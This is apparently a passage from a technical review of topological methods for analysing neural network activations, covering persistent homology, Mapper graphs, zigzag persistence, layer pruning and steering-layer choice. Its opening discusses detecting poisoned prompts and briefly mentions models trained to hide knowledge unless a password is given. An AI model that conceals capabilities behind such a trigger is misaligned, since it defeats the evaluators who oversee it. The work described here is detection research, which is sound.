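Components merged later in the poisoned clouds of all six models. These clouds usually had fewer loops, and the loops usually lasted longer. A simple classifier trained on the least redundant of the 41 numbers separated poisoned subsamples from clean ones without error. The team reports the same kind of change in two models that it had trained to hide their knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. It calls the pattern "topological compression", which is slightly confusing because the points in these clouds are farther apart.

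The topological classifier's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because it used 4,096 vectors at a time while the methods it was compared with used one. Even with single vectors from Mistral 7B, linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, was 99.5% accurate in layer 1 and 100% accurate in the other four layers. Logistic regression was only 87% accurate in layer 1, but that still implies that the two classes differ by about 2.25 standard deviations along some direction, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Averages of 4,096 vectors vary 64 times less, so they would be 144 standard deviations apart. A fair baseline would have classified each subsample by its average vector, and it would almost certainly have scored 100% too.

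The subsamples also overlap. The 64 subsamples of 4,096 vectors require 262,144 draws from each class, but neither class has more than about 62,000 vectors. Each vector therefore appears in at least four subsamples on average, and the test subsamples consist largely of vectors that were also in the training subsamples.

Fay's team is more interested in what distinguishes the clouds than in the score. The most important number for distinguishing them was the average death scale of the components, which equals the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree and so measures spacing. If every poisoned vector were 10% longer and nothing else differed, components would merge at a 10% larger scale and loops would last 10% longer, but the number of loops would stay the same. A change of size therefore cannot explain the drop in the number of loops. However, in the largest model, LLaMA3 70B,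 that number does not change in a consistent direction across layers.

A simpler measure that doesn't use homology gave a more specific result, relating the shape of the cloud to what the model did. For each vector, the team applied PCA to its nearest neighbours and compared the spread along the main direction with the spread along all the others. In the middle layers, attacks that the model carried out or ignored had more evenly spread neighbourhoods than clean prompts. Attacks that it refused had more compressed neighbourhoods.

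Fay and colleagues also built a point cloud from a single input. Each point represents a unit, plotted by its activations in two consecutive layers of Mistral 7B. Most units change little between layers, so the points lie near a diagonal line, and loops form where units depart from it. Clean inputs began with more loop structure and lost it with depth, while poisoned inputs gained it, and the two diverged clearly around layer 12. The signal disappeared when the team shuffled the units. In principle, this version could work on a single suspicious prompt, unlike the version that uses 4,096 inputs.

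*TIPS* also analyzes each prompt separately, treating the question's tokens as a point cloud. Seven numbers from the cloud's persistence diagrams, all from one layer, were enough to classify questions as well-posed or ill-posed with an average F1 score of 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for the strongest baseline. For sorting questions into nine categories, the scores were 39.4% and 36.6%. These are modest gains over strong baselines. Question length is a possible confound, because a longer question has more points and more chances to form a loop.

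### Following a model through fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* uses the same 41 numbers to follow four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. At each checkpoint, the team ran 250 helpful, 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts through the model and collected the last token's vector at five layers. They drew 64 subsamples of 160 vectors from each cloud of 250. They also computed the Wasserstein distance between the loop diagrams of successive checkpoints to measure how fast the shape was changing.

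The change was fastest near the start of training, peaking around step 20 of 300 in Gemma-3-1B and earlier in the larger models. To check that the timing was real, the team shuffled the order of the checkpoints. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the change was more concentrated early in training than it was after shuffling. In three of the four models, the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed at about 2 to 3% throughout, so the activations changed with little change in this aspect of behaviour.

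The movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points all showed the same early burst. These three ordinary statistics fell back to their baseline by about step 35, while the Wasserstein distance stayed higher. The team takes this as evidence that homology detects something the other measures don't.

The Wasserstein distance between checkpoints may reflect a real change in shape, but it could also come from accidental loops. The team found that a structureless Gaussian cloud of the same size has about 238 loops, all accidental. If individual vectors keep moving slightly, hundreds of these loops shift a little, and the Wasserstein distance adds up the shifts. None of the three ordinary statistics measures how far individual vectors move. The natural comparison would be the vectors' average movement between checkpoints, which would be easy to compute.

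The entropy of the components is just as uninformative on its own. A subsample of 160 points has 159 finite bars, so its entropy cannot exceed $\log 159 \approx 5.07$. The Gaussian cloud has an entropy of about 5.07, and the fine-tuned models have entropies close to that. The team reports this and relies on the 41 numbers together.

The paper also accounts for overlap between the subsamples. Two draws of 160 from the same 250 prompts share about 102 prompts on average, so treating the 64 draws as independent observations greatly exaggerates the significance of any difference. The team instead averages the draws and repeats the training with three random seeds. On that basis, the three kinds of training data were indistinguishable during the early burst, with $p$-values between 0.92 and 0.998. Some large differences appeared by the end of training, but that comparison has only one run for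 each kind of data, which is too few for a significance test.

### Loops that were already known

Researchers can fairly test persistent homology by checking whether it finds loops they have good independent reasons to expect. The clearest case is a small network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Such networks often memorise their training examples first, then suddenly learn to solve new ones much later. Researchers call this grokking.

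In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 197, as on a clock with 197 hours. They treated the network's learned vectors for the 197 numbers, each with 128 entries, as points. The longest-lived loop had a persistence of about 0.08 while the network was memorising, and this rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 when the network began to generalise. A simpler kind of network showed an even larger rise. When they scrambled 20% or more of the training labels, the networks no longer generalised and persistence did not show this rise.

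Other statistics detected the same transition. An estimate of the cloud's dimension fell from between 20 and 25 to about 5. Fourier analysis also showed which frequencies the network used, which is more informative than the presence of a loop. But it requires the numbers in their proper order, so the analyst must already suspect a periodic pattern. Persistent homology found the loop using only the distances between points. On handwritten digits, where no one expects a global ring, Tang and colleagues found only diffuse changes.

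*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) uses persistent homology to test whether the circle in PCA plots of these networks is an artifact of projection. It finds a loop in the full space that persists far longer than loops in random point clouds, which rules out an artifact.

Persistent homology is harder to apply to large language models. The best-known loops in their activations represent the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found these loops in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without using homology, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that point roughly the same way, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked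 at PCA plots of the results. In one group, the days lay around a circle in calendar order. Experiments that altered these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use them to work out which day comes a given number of days after another.

*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* describes an attempt to replace visual inspection with a calculation. Its author took groups of directions from an existing autoencoder for GPT-2, reconstructed the vectors, kept the first 20 PCA components, and scored each point cloud by how strongly a single loop dominated. The search did not recover the days of the week or the months of the year. One high-scoring group had three loops of moderate strength, and its tokens were mostly fragments from the beginnings of texts, many of them a capital "E".

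The author blames the missing circles on the autoencoder and the sample of a million tokens, which is plausible because the circles did not show up in the PCA plots either. Persistent homology can't find a loop that the cloud doesn't contain, so the attempt doesn't show whether the method would have worked on the clouds that Engels and colleagues used. The $p$-values in the post are weak evidence because they rank each group against the other groups, so about 5% of groups will fall below 0.05 whatever the data.

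The raw activations would probably hide the loop. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected 49,678 snippets of web text that end in the name of a day and measured the vectors for those names in Llama-3.1-8B. Even in the plane where the circle is clearest, the vectors for one day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. If the scatter is roughly Gaussian, about one vector in eleven lies more than a full radius from the centre of its own cluster, so the middle of the ring fills up. The model's other 4,094 dimensions would add the kind of noise that Damrich's team studied.

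Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the vectors for all seven days together. To remove that shift, the team ended every snippet with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the vectors formed seven separate clusters. Persistent homology then detects the ring easily, but the correction requires the analyst to know about the days of the week beforehand, and a PCA plot of the corrected vectors also shows the ring.

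A detected loop would also not have proved that the model represents days on a continuous ring, because seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 produce a loop that lasts from 0.87 to 1.95. The diagram can help distinguish the two cases, because seven tight clusters leave six components that merge late, while the points of a filled ring all merge early.

Gupta and colleagues found that the arcs between the days are empty and probably meaningless. Engels's team had suggested that positions between two days might represent the time of day. But when Gupta's team pushed a vector halfway towards the next day along the ring, the hour the model predicted changed by only about a minute. A push of the same size off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved vectors towards the centre of the ring rather than into the arcs.

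Persistent homology doesn't show what a loop represents, even when the loop is genuine. In *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, Grande and Meilă (2026) propose a method for interpreting loops. The user supplies a list of angles that might explain the data, and the method calculates how many times each angle winds around each detected loop. It then picks the smoothest set of angles that accounts for all the loops, and reports any loop that none of them explains. They tested it on simulated molecules, where the angles are rotations around chemical bonds, and on recordings of brain cells that track the direction of an animal's head. To interpret a loop in a language model this way, the analyst would first have to think of the right angle to include.

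## How structure changes from layer to layer

A Mapper graph or a persistence diagram describes one layer at a time. Rathore and colleagues drew nine graphs for nine layers of InceptionV1, with no edges between them. The layers also have different activation spaces. Layer 3a outputs 256 numbers per position and layer 4a outputs 512, so no distance is defined between a point in one and a point in the other. The layers do share the same inputs, so when researchers say that clusters split or merge across layers, they mean that the same inputs share a cluster in one layer but not in another.

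### Matching nodes by shared inputs

Suppose a cloud contains 12 images: horses (1 to 4), deer (5 to 8) and ships (9 to 12). In an earlier layer, the Mapper graph has nodes A {1–8}, B {9–11} and C {11, 12}. In a later layer, it has nodes P {1–4}, Q {4–8} and R {9–12}. The following table shows how many images each earlier node shares with each later node.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0 |
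| B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Node A splits into P and Q, which separate the horses from the deer except for image 4, a horse that appears in both nodes. Nodes B and C merge into R.

Yan and colleagues automate this in TopoAlign. They combine two Mapper graphs into one joint graph by adding an edge between any two nodes from different graphs that share an input. The software then draws the two graphs so that nodes with shared inputs sit in similar places, searches for matching regions, and shows which clusters persist, split or merge within each region. One example compares the last layer of BERT-base after two and six rounds of fine-tuning. The same method can compare two layers, two models, or images and their captions.

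A single shared input is weak evidence that two nodes match. Two unrelated nodes that each hold 1,000 of 50,000 inputs will share about 20 by chance, so the analyst should compare the number of shared inputs with the number expected from the nodes' sizes.

The clustering alone can also produce a split. In TopoAlign, Yan's team builds both graphs with identical settings to make their resolution comparable. But one joining distance may not suit both layers, as the elbow distances for InceptionV1 showed. To show that node A really splits, an analyst would have to find the split over a range of joining distances in both layers.

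Convolutional layers pose another difficulty if the analyst draws a new random position in every layer. The vector for image 4 may come from a horse's leg in one layer and from grass in the next, so two nodes can share an image even though their vectors come from different parts of it. Choosing positions that correspond to the same part of the image would reduce this problem, although vectors in later layers also depend on a wider area of the image.

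### Known shapes passing through a network

A point cloud's Betti numbers, which count its components, loops and voids, do not depend on its coordinates, so they can be compared across layers without matching anything between them. In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) trained small networks to separate two classes whose shapes they had designed, then computed these numbers for each class after every layer.

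| Data set | Class a | Betti numbers | Class b | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine discs | 9, 0 | A sheet with nine holes around them | 1, 9 |
| D-II | Nine solid rings | 9, 9, 0 | Nine solid rings, each linked with one of class a | 9, 9, 0 |
| D-III | Nine spheres | 9, 0, 9 | A larger sphere outside and a ball inside each one | 18, 0, 9 |

The networks had up to ten layers, most with 15 units. The team trained at least 30 networks for each design, until the networks made no errors on the training points and had an error rate of about 0.01% on new ones.

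To count holes in a layer, the team linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance by the number of links between two points. This distance doesn't depend on how far a layer stretches or shrinks the cloud. For D-I, they linked each point to 14 neighbours and joined points at most two links apart. They could choose these values only because they already knew the correct Betti numbers for the original data and could check that the values reproduced them. They then used the same values for every layer.

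The Betti numbers fell with depth in all three data sets. In a smaller example with five discs and three units per layer, one trained network had 5 components after layer 2, then 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 after the following layers. Loops in the linked rings lasted longest. In shallower networks, most of the reduction happened in the last layers rather than evenly across all of them. Narrowing one layer to three units forced a large change at that layer.

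How quickly the Betti numbers fell also depended on the nonlinear function. They fell fastest with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and more slowly with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. With hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped curve, they fell slowest and sometimes rose.

Naitzat and colleagues attribute this to whether the activation function can change topology. ReLU can fold a shape or collapse part of it to a point. Tanh is continuous and reversible, so in exact arithmetic it cannot join two pieces or fill a hole. They suggest that it does so in practice because computers round numbers.

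Leaky ReLU is a problem for this explanation because it is also continuous and reversible but simplified the data faster than tanh. The counts can also fall without rounding if a layer shrinks the gap between two discs below the spacing of the sampled points. The software then counts one component even though the discs never touch, so some of the measured simplification may be a change in geometry rather than topology.

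The end point is unsurprising because the team trained the networks until their outputs were close to 0 for one class and 1 for the other, which forces each class into a small region. This training target doesn't require the middle layers to remove holes early, however. Two linked rings cannot be separated in three dimensions without breaking, but in a layer with 15 units they can slide apart with both loops intact. A network could separate the classes this way and leave the loops until the end, so the gradual decline is a finding about how these networks work and not just a result of the training target.

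### Tests on real data

Nobody knows the right scale for real data. Naitzat's team reduced images of handwritten digits to 50 principal components each, then trained networks with ten layers of ten units to tell zeros from other digits. The table gives the total number of connected components, loops and voids for the zeros.

| Function | Scale | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
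|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The steep decline appears only at the smallest scale. At scale 3.5, the zeros form a single piece without holes from the start, so the network has nothing to simplify. At scale 2.5, the count for tanh doubles between the input and layer 6. The order of the three activation functions is the same as in the artificial data.

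Results for pulsar signals, banknotes and faulty motors were similar. For genuine banknotes, the ReLU network ended with one component and the tanh network with two. All three datasets are small tables of measurements, with 4 to 49 numbers per item, and the team used the same network shape for each.

Researchers disagree about whether the decline is general. In 2021, Matthew Wheeler, Jose Bouza and Peter Bubenik found that topological complexity often rose during training and did not fall at every layer. They used persistence landscapes, which turn a persistence diagram into a series of curves. Longer-lasting features make the curves higher, so stretching a point cloud raises the measured complexity even if the number of holes stays the same, unless the analyst rescales the vectors. Counting holes and measuring their persistence can therefore give opposite trends for the same network.

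Suresh and colleagues supported the original finding in *On characterizing the evolution of embedding space of neural networks using algebraic topology* (2023). Using larger image networks and real photographs, they found that Betti numbers fell with depth to their lowest possible values. They computed homology from grids of small cubes rather than from the Vietoris–Rips complex, so their counts are not directly comparable with those of either earlier study. Applying all three measures to the same networks, with and without rescaling, would settle much of the disagreement.

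### Distances between layers

Betti numbers reduce a layer to a few counts at one scale. Purvine and colleagues instead compared whole persistence diagrams for the layers of ResNet-18, using the sliced Wasserstein distance. This method projects the points of two diagrams onto many lines, sorts them along each line, and averages the differences. It takes much less computation than finding the best pairing of points in the plane.

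A table of these distances for all pairs of layers showed a grid pattern. ResNet-18 is built from blocks that each add their input back to their output, so layers at the same position in different blocks may resemble one another more than they resemble neighbouring layers. The pattern was reproducible across networks trained from 100 random seeds, with a correlation of about 0.91.

However, the distance failed a sensitivity test. Such tests remove part of the information in a layer, usually by deleting principal components, and check whether the measure changes. A distance can be reproducible because it reflects the network's design, yet still miss changes that affect the network's answers.

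Diagrams also don't record which input is at which position. Suppose the vectors of 12 inputs in one layer lie at the 12 hour marks on the clock face, and the next layer moves each input $h$ to position $5h$, counting round the clock. Input 1 moves to 5 o'clock, input 2 moves to 10 o'clock and input 3 stays at 3 o'clock. The 12 positions are the same as before, so the diagrams are identical and the distance between them is zero. But inputs 1 and 2, which were neighbours, are now five hours apart.

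The most common similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), would detect this. For tables $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input and one column per unit, each column centred on zero, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if one cloud is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other with every input in its place, and 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. For the rearranged clock it is exactly 0. CKA has the opposite weakness from the diagrams. Directions with large variance dominate it, so a small loop or a narrow gap between two clusters can appear or disappear with little effect on the score.

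Serguei Barannikov and colleagues introduced Representation Topology Divergence in 2022. It takes two clouds of the same inputs, links inputs that are close in either cloud, and measures the range of scales over which the extra links change the topology of one cloud. It would be large for the rearranged clock. For most comparisons between layers, a measure like this is better than a distance between separate persistence diagrams because it depends on both the shape and the inputs that form it.

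### Distances between Mapper graphs

Two Mapper graphs usually have different numbers of nodes, so an analyst cannot compare them entry by entry. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of the Ball Mapper Graph* (2026) explains why optimal transport suits this problem. Each node receives a weight $\mu_i$ in one graph and $\nu_j$ in the other, with a total of one in each graph. A transport plan $\pi_{ij}$ specifies how much weight moves from node $i$ to node $j$, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

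$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=\mu_i,\quad \sum_i\pi_{ij}=\nu_j$$

Weight going from one node to several represents a split, and weight going from several nodes to one represents a merger.

The choice of weights can force a plan to move weight between nodes that have no images in common. In the example with horses, deer and ships, one image in each graph belongs to two nodes, so the nodes contain 13 entries in total. If each node's weight is proportional to its number of entries, A has 8/13 and P and Q together have 9/13. Any plan must then move 1/13 from the ship nodes to the horse and deer nodes. Dividing each image's weight equally among its nodes avoids this, because A then has 8/12 and so do P and Q together.

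The cost $c_{ij}$ is harder to define because nodes in different layers have no distance between them. Zhou, Jenne and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations*, treat each Mapper graph as a hypergraph, in which an edge can join any number of vertices. Their method finds probabilistic matchings for the vertices and the hyperedges. The usual way to do this, called co-optimal transport, is to minimise

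$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_{e,f}\big|\omega(i,e)-\omega'(j,f)\big|^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\xi_{ef}$$

where $\omega(i,e)$ describes how vertex $i$ relates to hyperedge $e$ in one graph and $\omega'$ does the same for the other. The plan $\pi$ matches vertices, and $\xi$ matches hyperedges. The cost is low if matched vertices have similar relations to matched hyperedges.

Zhou and colleagues applied their distance to 16 convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. They used 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and took one activation vector per image, chosen either at random or from the foreground. They also used the distance to measure how much structure a Mapper graph loses as its cover becomes coarser. The main advantages of the distance are that standard software can compute it and that its matchings show which parts of two graphs correspond. The interleaving distance has stronger theory behind it, but approximating it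 within a factor of three is NP-hard even for tree-shaped Reeb graphs, so no known algorithm can do this quickly for all large graphs.

If the distance between graphs depends only on their patterns of connections, a chain of ships in one layer can match a chain of deer in the next. The table of shared inputs is a simple way to check for such mismatches. The distance also needs a baseline, because two random draws of vectors from the same layer give different graphs. A distance between layers 8 and 12 is meaningful only if it exceeds the typical distance between two draws from layer 8. *Mapper Comparison with Wasserstein Metrics* (2018) proposed a transport distance for measuring the stability of Mapper graphs in this way and for detecting model drift.

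*Towards an Optimal Bound for the Interleaving Distance on Mapper Graphs* (2025) avoids part of the computational difficulty by optimising an upper bound on the interleaving distance. In a test on pictures of shapes, with height as the lens, nearest-neighbour classification was 91.67% accurate. The bound is small only if two graphs agree in both structure and lens values. A layer whose activation vectors were twice as long would therefore look different even if nothing else had changed, so the analyst would have to rescale the vectors first.

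### Zigzag persistence

Zigzag persistence follows individual holes through the layers. Ordinary persistent homology needs a growing sequence in which each complex contains the one before. Layers do not form such a sequence, because two inputs that are neighbours in one layer may not be neighbours in the next. The solution is to insert between each pair of layers the part they have in common:

$$K_1 \supseteq K_1\cap K_2 \subseteq K_2 \supseteq K_2\cap K_3 \subseteq K_3\supseteq\cdots$$

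Let $K_\ell$ be the complex for layer $\ell$, with the inputs as its points. Some inclusions in the sequence point forwards and others backwards, which is why the method is called zigzag persistence. As *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the homology of any such sequence still splits into intervals in only one way, so every hole has a birth layer and a death layer.

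Suppose five inputs have the links AB, BC, CD, DA and AE in one layer. The first four links form a loop, and E is linked only to A. In the next layer, E has moved between D and A, so the links are AB, BC, CD, DE and EA. Each layer has one loop, so a count of loops would show no change. But the links present in both layers are AB, BC, CD and AE, which form no loop, so zigzag persistence records the death of one loop and the birth of another. If the link DA had remained, the old loop would have continued. In the rearranged clock, no two neighbours stay neighbours, so its loop also ends and a new one begins.

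In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) used this method on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers. Each point was the activation vector of a prompt's last token. In every layer, they linked each prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filled in a triangle wherever three prompts were all linked to each other. They repeated the analysis on 16 sets of 500 prompts.

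Their main measure is inter-layer persistence, the share of loops in layer $\ell_1$ that survive in every layer up to $\ell_2$:

$$\mathcal{Z}(\ell_1,\ell_2)=\frac{\text{loops alive from }\ell_1\text{ through }\ell_2}{\beta_1(\ell_1)}$$

If layer 10 has 1,000 loops and 300 of them last through layer 15, the value is 0.3. For each layer, the team averages these values over all other layers, giving more weight to either nearby or distant ones.

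In the early layers, many loops formed and soon disappeared. Loops that formed in the middle layers lasted longest. A long stretch of later layers had few new loops and only small adjustments. In the last two or three layers, many new loops formed and the old ones ended. The larger Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. Shuffling the words within each prompt reduced persistence in the second half of Llama 3, so the pattern depends partly on the text making sense.

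Most of these loops probably mean nothing individually. The team found tens of thousands per layer, and linked each prompt to its four nearest neighbours because this gave the largest number of holes. A graph of 8,000 prompts with four links each can have at most about 24,000 loops, and a structureless cloud of points would also have many. Their survival from layer to layer mainly indicates whether prompts keep the same neighbours. The share of each prompt's four nearest neighbours that stay the same between layers might well show the same four phases and would be much easier to compute.

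A small example with months is easier to interpret. The team gave Mistral 7B twelve prompts, each asking for the month four months after a given one, and linked each prompt's vector to its two nearest neighbours. The vectors for the month names formed a loop in layers 5 to 14, and those for the final word, where the model must produce the answer, formed one in layers 21 to 32. The words before the month were identical in every prompt, which removes the scatter from context that Gupta and colleagues found in the days of the week. The order of the loops suggests that the first represents the question and the second the answer, although only an intervention could show that the model uses them in its computation.

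Researchers can also apply zigzag persistence to successive stages of training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, propose using it to record how a model gains, loses and recovers abilities. They require robustness tests, comparisons with null models and separate tests of behaviour before anyone treats a new hole as a possible new ability. Studies of layers would benefit from the same checks.

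### Choosing layers to remove

If a stretch of layers hardly changes how prompts relate to each other, a developer may be able to remove it to make the model smaller and faster. Gardinazzi and colleagues removed 8 to 11 of the 32 layers by cutting every layer whose average persistence, weighted towards short-lived loops, was within 10% of the maximum.

They compared the result with two earlier criteria from 2024, angular distance and Block Influence, which both identify layers whose output vectors closely resemble their input vectors. Both require the number of layers to remove to be set in advance, so the team used the number from the topological method. The two criteria selected the same layers as each other. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy after topological pruning, then after similarity pruning, with the full model's accuracy in brackets.

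| Model | Layers cut by topology | Layers cut by similarity | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20–27 | 21–28 | 37.4 / 44.0 (45.7) | 44.7 / 42.8 (58.5) | 68.7 / 67.7 (74.4) |
| Llama 3 | 20–28 | 20–28 | 53.4 / 53.4 (65.1) | 41.6 / 41.6 (61.4) | 70.0 / 70.0 (77.1) |
| Mistral | 20–29 | 19–28 | 53.2 / 38.2 (62.4) | 36.7 / 34.5 (62.8) | 66.5 / 63.8 (77.4) |
| Pythia | 19–29 | 18–28 | not tested | 31.4 / 35.0 (49.7) | 55.7 / 58.1 (63.3) |

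MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and the other two test common sense. Topological pruning was better in five comparisons, equal in three and worse in three, so the two approaches performed about equally well. Both reduced accuracy considerably.

The chosen blocks are identical in Llama 3 and differ by a shift of one layer in Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia. Removing layer 29 of Mistral instead of layer 19 raised its MMLU score by 15 points. On CommonsenseQA, another test of common sense, the same exchange raised the score from 30.6% to 62.3%. In Llama 2, a similar exchange worked against the topological choice, which scored 38.4% against 52.8%. Because one layer can change scores this much, 11 comparisons on four models cannot show which criterion is better. Each model has only 22 to 25 possible blocks of the right length, so the team could have tested them all and reported where each method's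 choice ranked.

*Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* extends the use of zigzag persistence to models that process images and text together.

### Choosing layers to retrain or steer

Topological scores can also identify layers to retrain. *AdaBet* (2025) ranks layers by the number of loops in their activations, without having to train any of them first. For a VGG-16 network adapted to photographs of pet breeds, the loop counts followed a similar pattern to the accuracy from retraining each layer alone, averaged over five runs. The number of DBSCAN clusters in a UMAP map gave a similar but coarser ranking.

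Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. To find the vector, a developer collects pairs of inputs that do and do not show the desired behaviour, and averages the differences between their activation vectors. The result depends heavily on the layer. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, choose it from the differences themselves. They rescale every unit to a standard spread, treat the difference $\delta_i$ for each pair as a point, and score the layer by the total length of the minimum spanning tree:

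$$s=\sum_{e\in\mathrm{MST}(\{\delta_i\})}\text{length}(e)$$

The score equals the total persistence of the cloud's components, so it does not depend on loops. Shifting every point by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, and doubling the distances between points doubles it. The score therefore measures how much the individual differences vary around their average.

The main competing method, LayerNavigator, gives higher scores to layers where the two kinds of input are easy to separate and the individual differences point the same way. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more variation between examples raises their own score but lowers the measure of separation, so the two methods can rank layers in opposite orders. The proof does not show which order is better for steering. A single average vector might work worse where the examples vary more, so the argument for their method depends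 on the experiments.

The team tested five models on six personality traits, using about 700 pairs to find each vector and 100 more examples to test it. The table shows the average probability of the desired answer, in per cent, when steering one layer. The last column uses a version of the score in which every difference is scaled to the same length before the tree is built.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
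|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

The team also steered two or three layers at once and compared the results with LayerNavigator's in 15 cases, counting ten wins, one tie and four losses. The directions-only version has this record by itself, while the main version has seven wins, one tie and seven losses. With three layers steered on Qwen-3B, the directions-only version reached 79.7% and the main version 61.1%, which is worse than no steering.

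This result fits poorly with the theory, because Nguyen's team argues that other methods fail by ignoring the lengths of the differences, and the better version ignores them too. It gives higher scores to a wide spread of directions, nearly the opposite of the agreement that LayerNavigator selects for. The large gains also come mostly from one model. On Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, choosing a single layer at random scored within half a point of every other method.

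## What the graphs show that scatter maps miss

A flat scatter map can show at most three class centres at equal distances from one another. In general, $C$ equally spaced points need $C-1$ dimensions, so ten class centres need nine. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models, gives the same limit for a network layer, where $d$ units allow at most $d+1$ equally spaced class averages. A layer with 512 units therefore has more than enough room for ten.

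Trained classifiers come close to this arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers and examined the last layer of each. Each class tightened, as described earlier, and the class averages moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, measured from the overall average. Equal lengths and angles would put every pair of classes equally far apart. The finding concerns training images and the last layer, so equal spacing is an idealisation elsewhere.

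PCA cannot show ten equally distant classes well in two dimensions. Their averages spread equally in nine perpendicular directions, so even the best plane keeps only two ninths of that spread, or 22%. A method that can place points freely also has to make some classes look closer than others. If it spaces the ten averages evenly around a circle, opposite classes are 3.2 times as far apart as neighbouring ones. A reader might conclude that cats are closer to dogs than to ships, although all three are equally far apart in the network's activations.

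Persistent homology can show that classes are equally spaced, because ten tight, equally spaced clusters all merge at the same scale. A Mapper graph doesn't record distances, so it avoids showing false ones but can't distinguish ten equally spaced classes from ten unevenly spaced ones.

A map that only kept neighbours together might still be useful. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies this weaker requirement. In its strict form, every pair of neighbours must lie closer than some distance $r$ on the map, and every other pair must lie at least $r$ apart. In a plane, a point can then have at most five neighbours no two of which are neighbours of each other, because any two of them must be more than 60° apart as seen from that point. In 512 dimensions, it can have at least 1,024. A drawn graph has no such limit because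 its edges show which nodes are neighbours, regardless of their length.

Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all possible neighbour graphs on $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows with $\log n$, even under a looser requirement. The problem also affects data with clear clusters. However, activation clouds are not random graphs, and the general bound is weak at realistic sizes, at about 2.7 dimensions for 300,000 points. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all data, but a particular layer may still have a good map.

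### How much t-SNE and UMAP distort

Most measurements of distortion in scatter maps come from single-cell genomics, where each point is a cell and each coordinate is the activity of a gene. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets (one minus the fraction of their union that they share) was above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means the sets share about 14 of their 30 neighbours.

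The maps distorted larger distances too. Within small groups of cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew between 4-fold and 200-fold. Chari and Pachter also found over 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which the cells were all equally far apart. Some of these groups were tight and others were loose, but they looked the same on the UMAP map.

In "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics", Tara Chari and Lior Pachter conclude that two-dimensional maps of single-cell data are counterproductive for exploring it. To show how arbitrary a map can be, they trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of distance.

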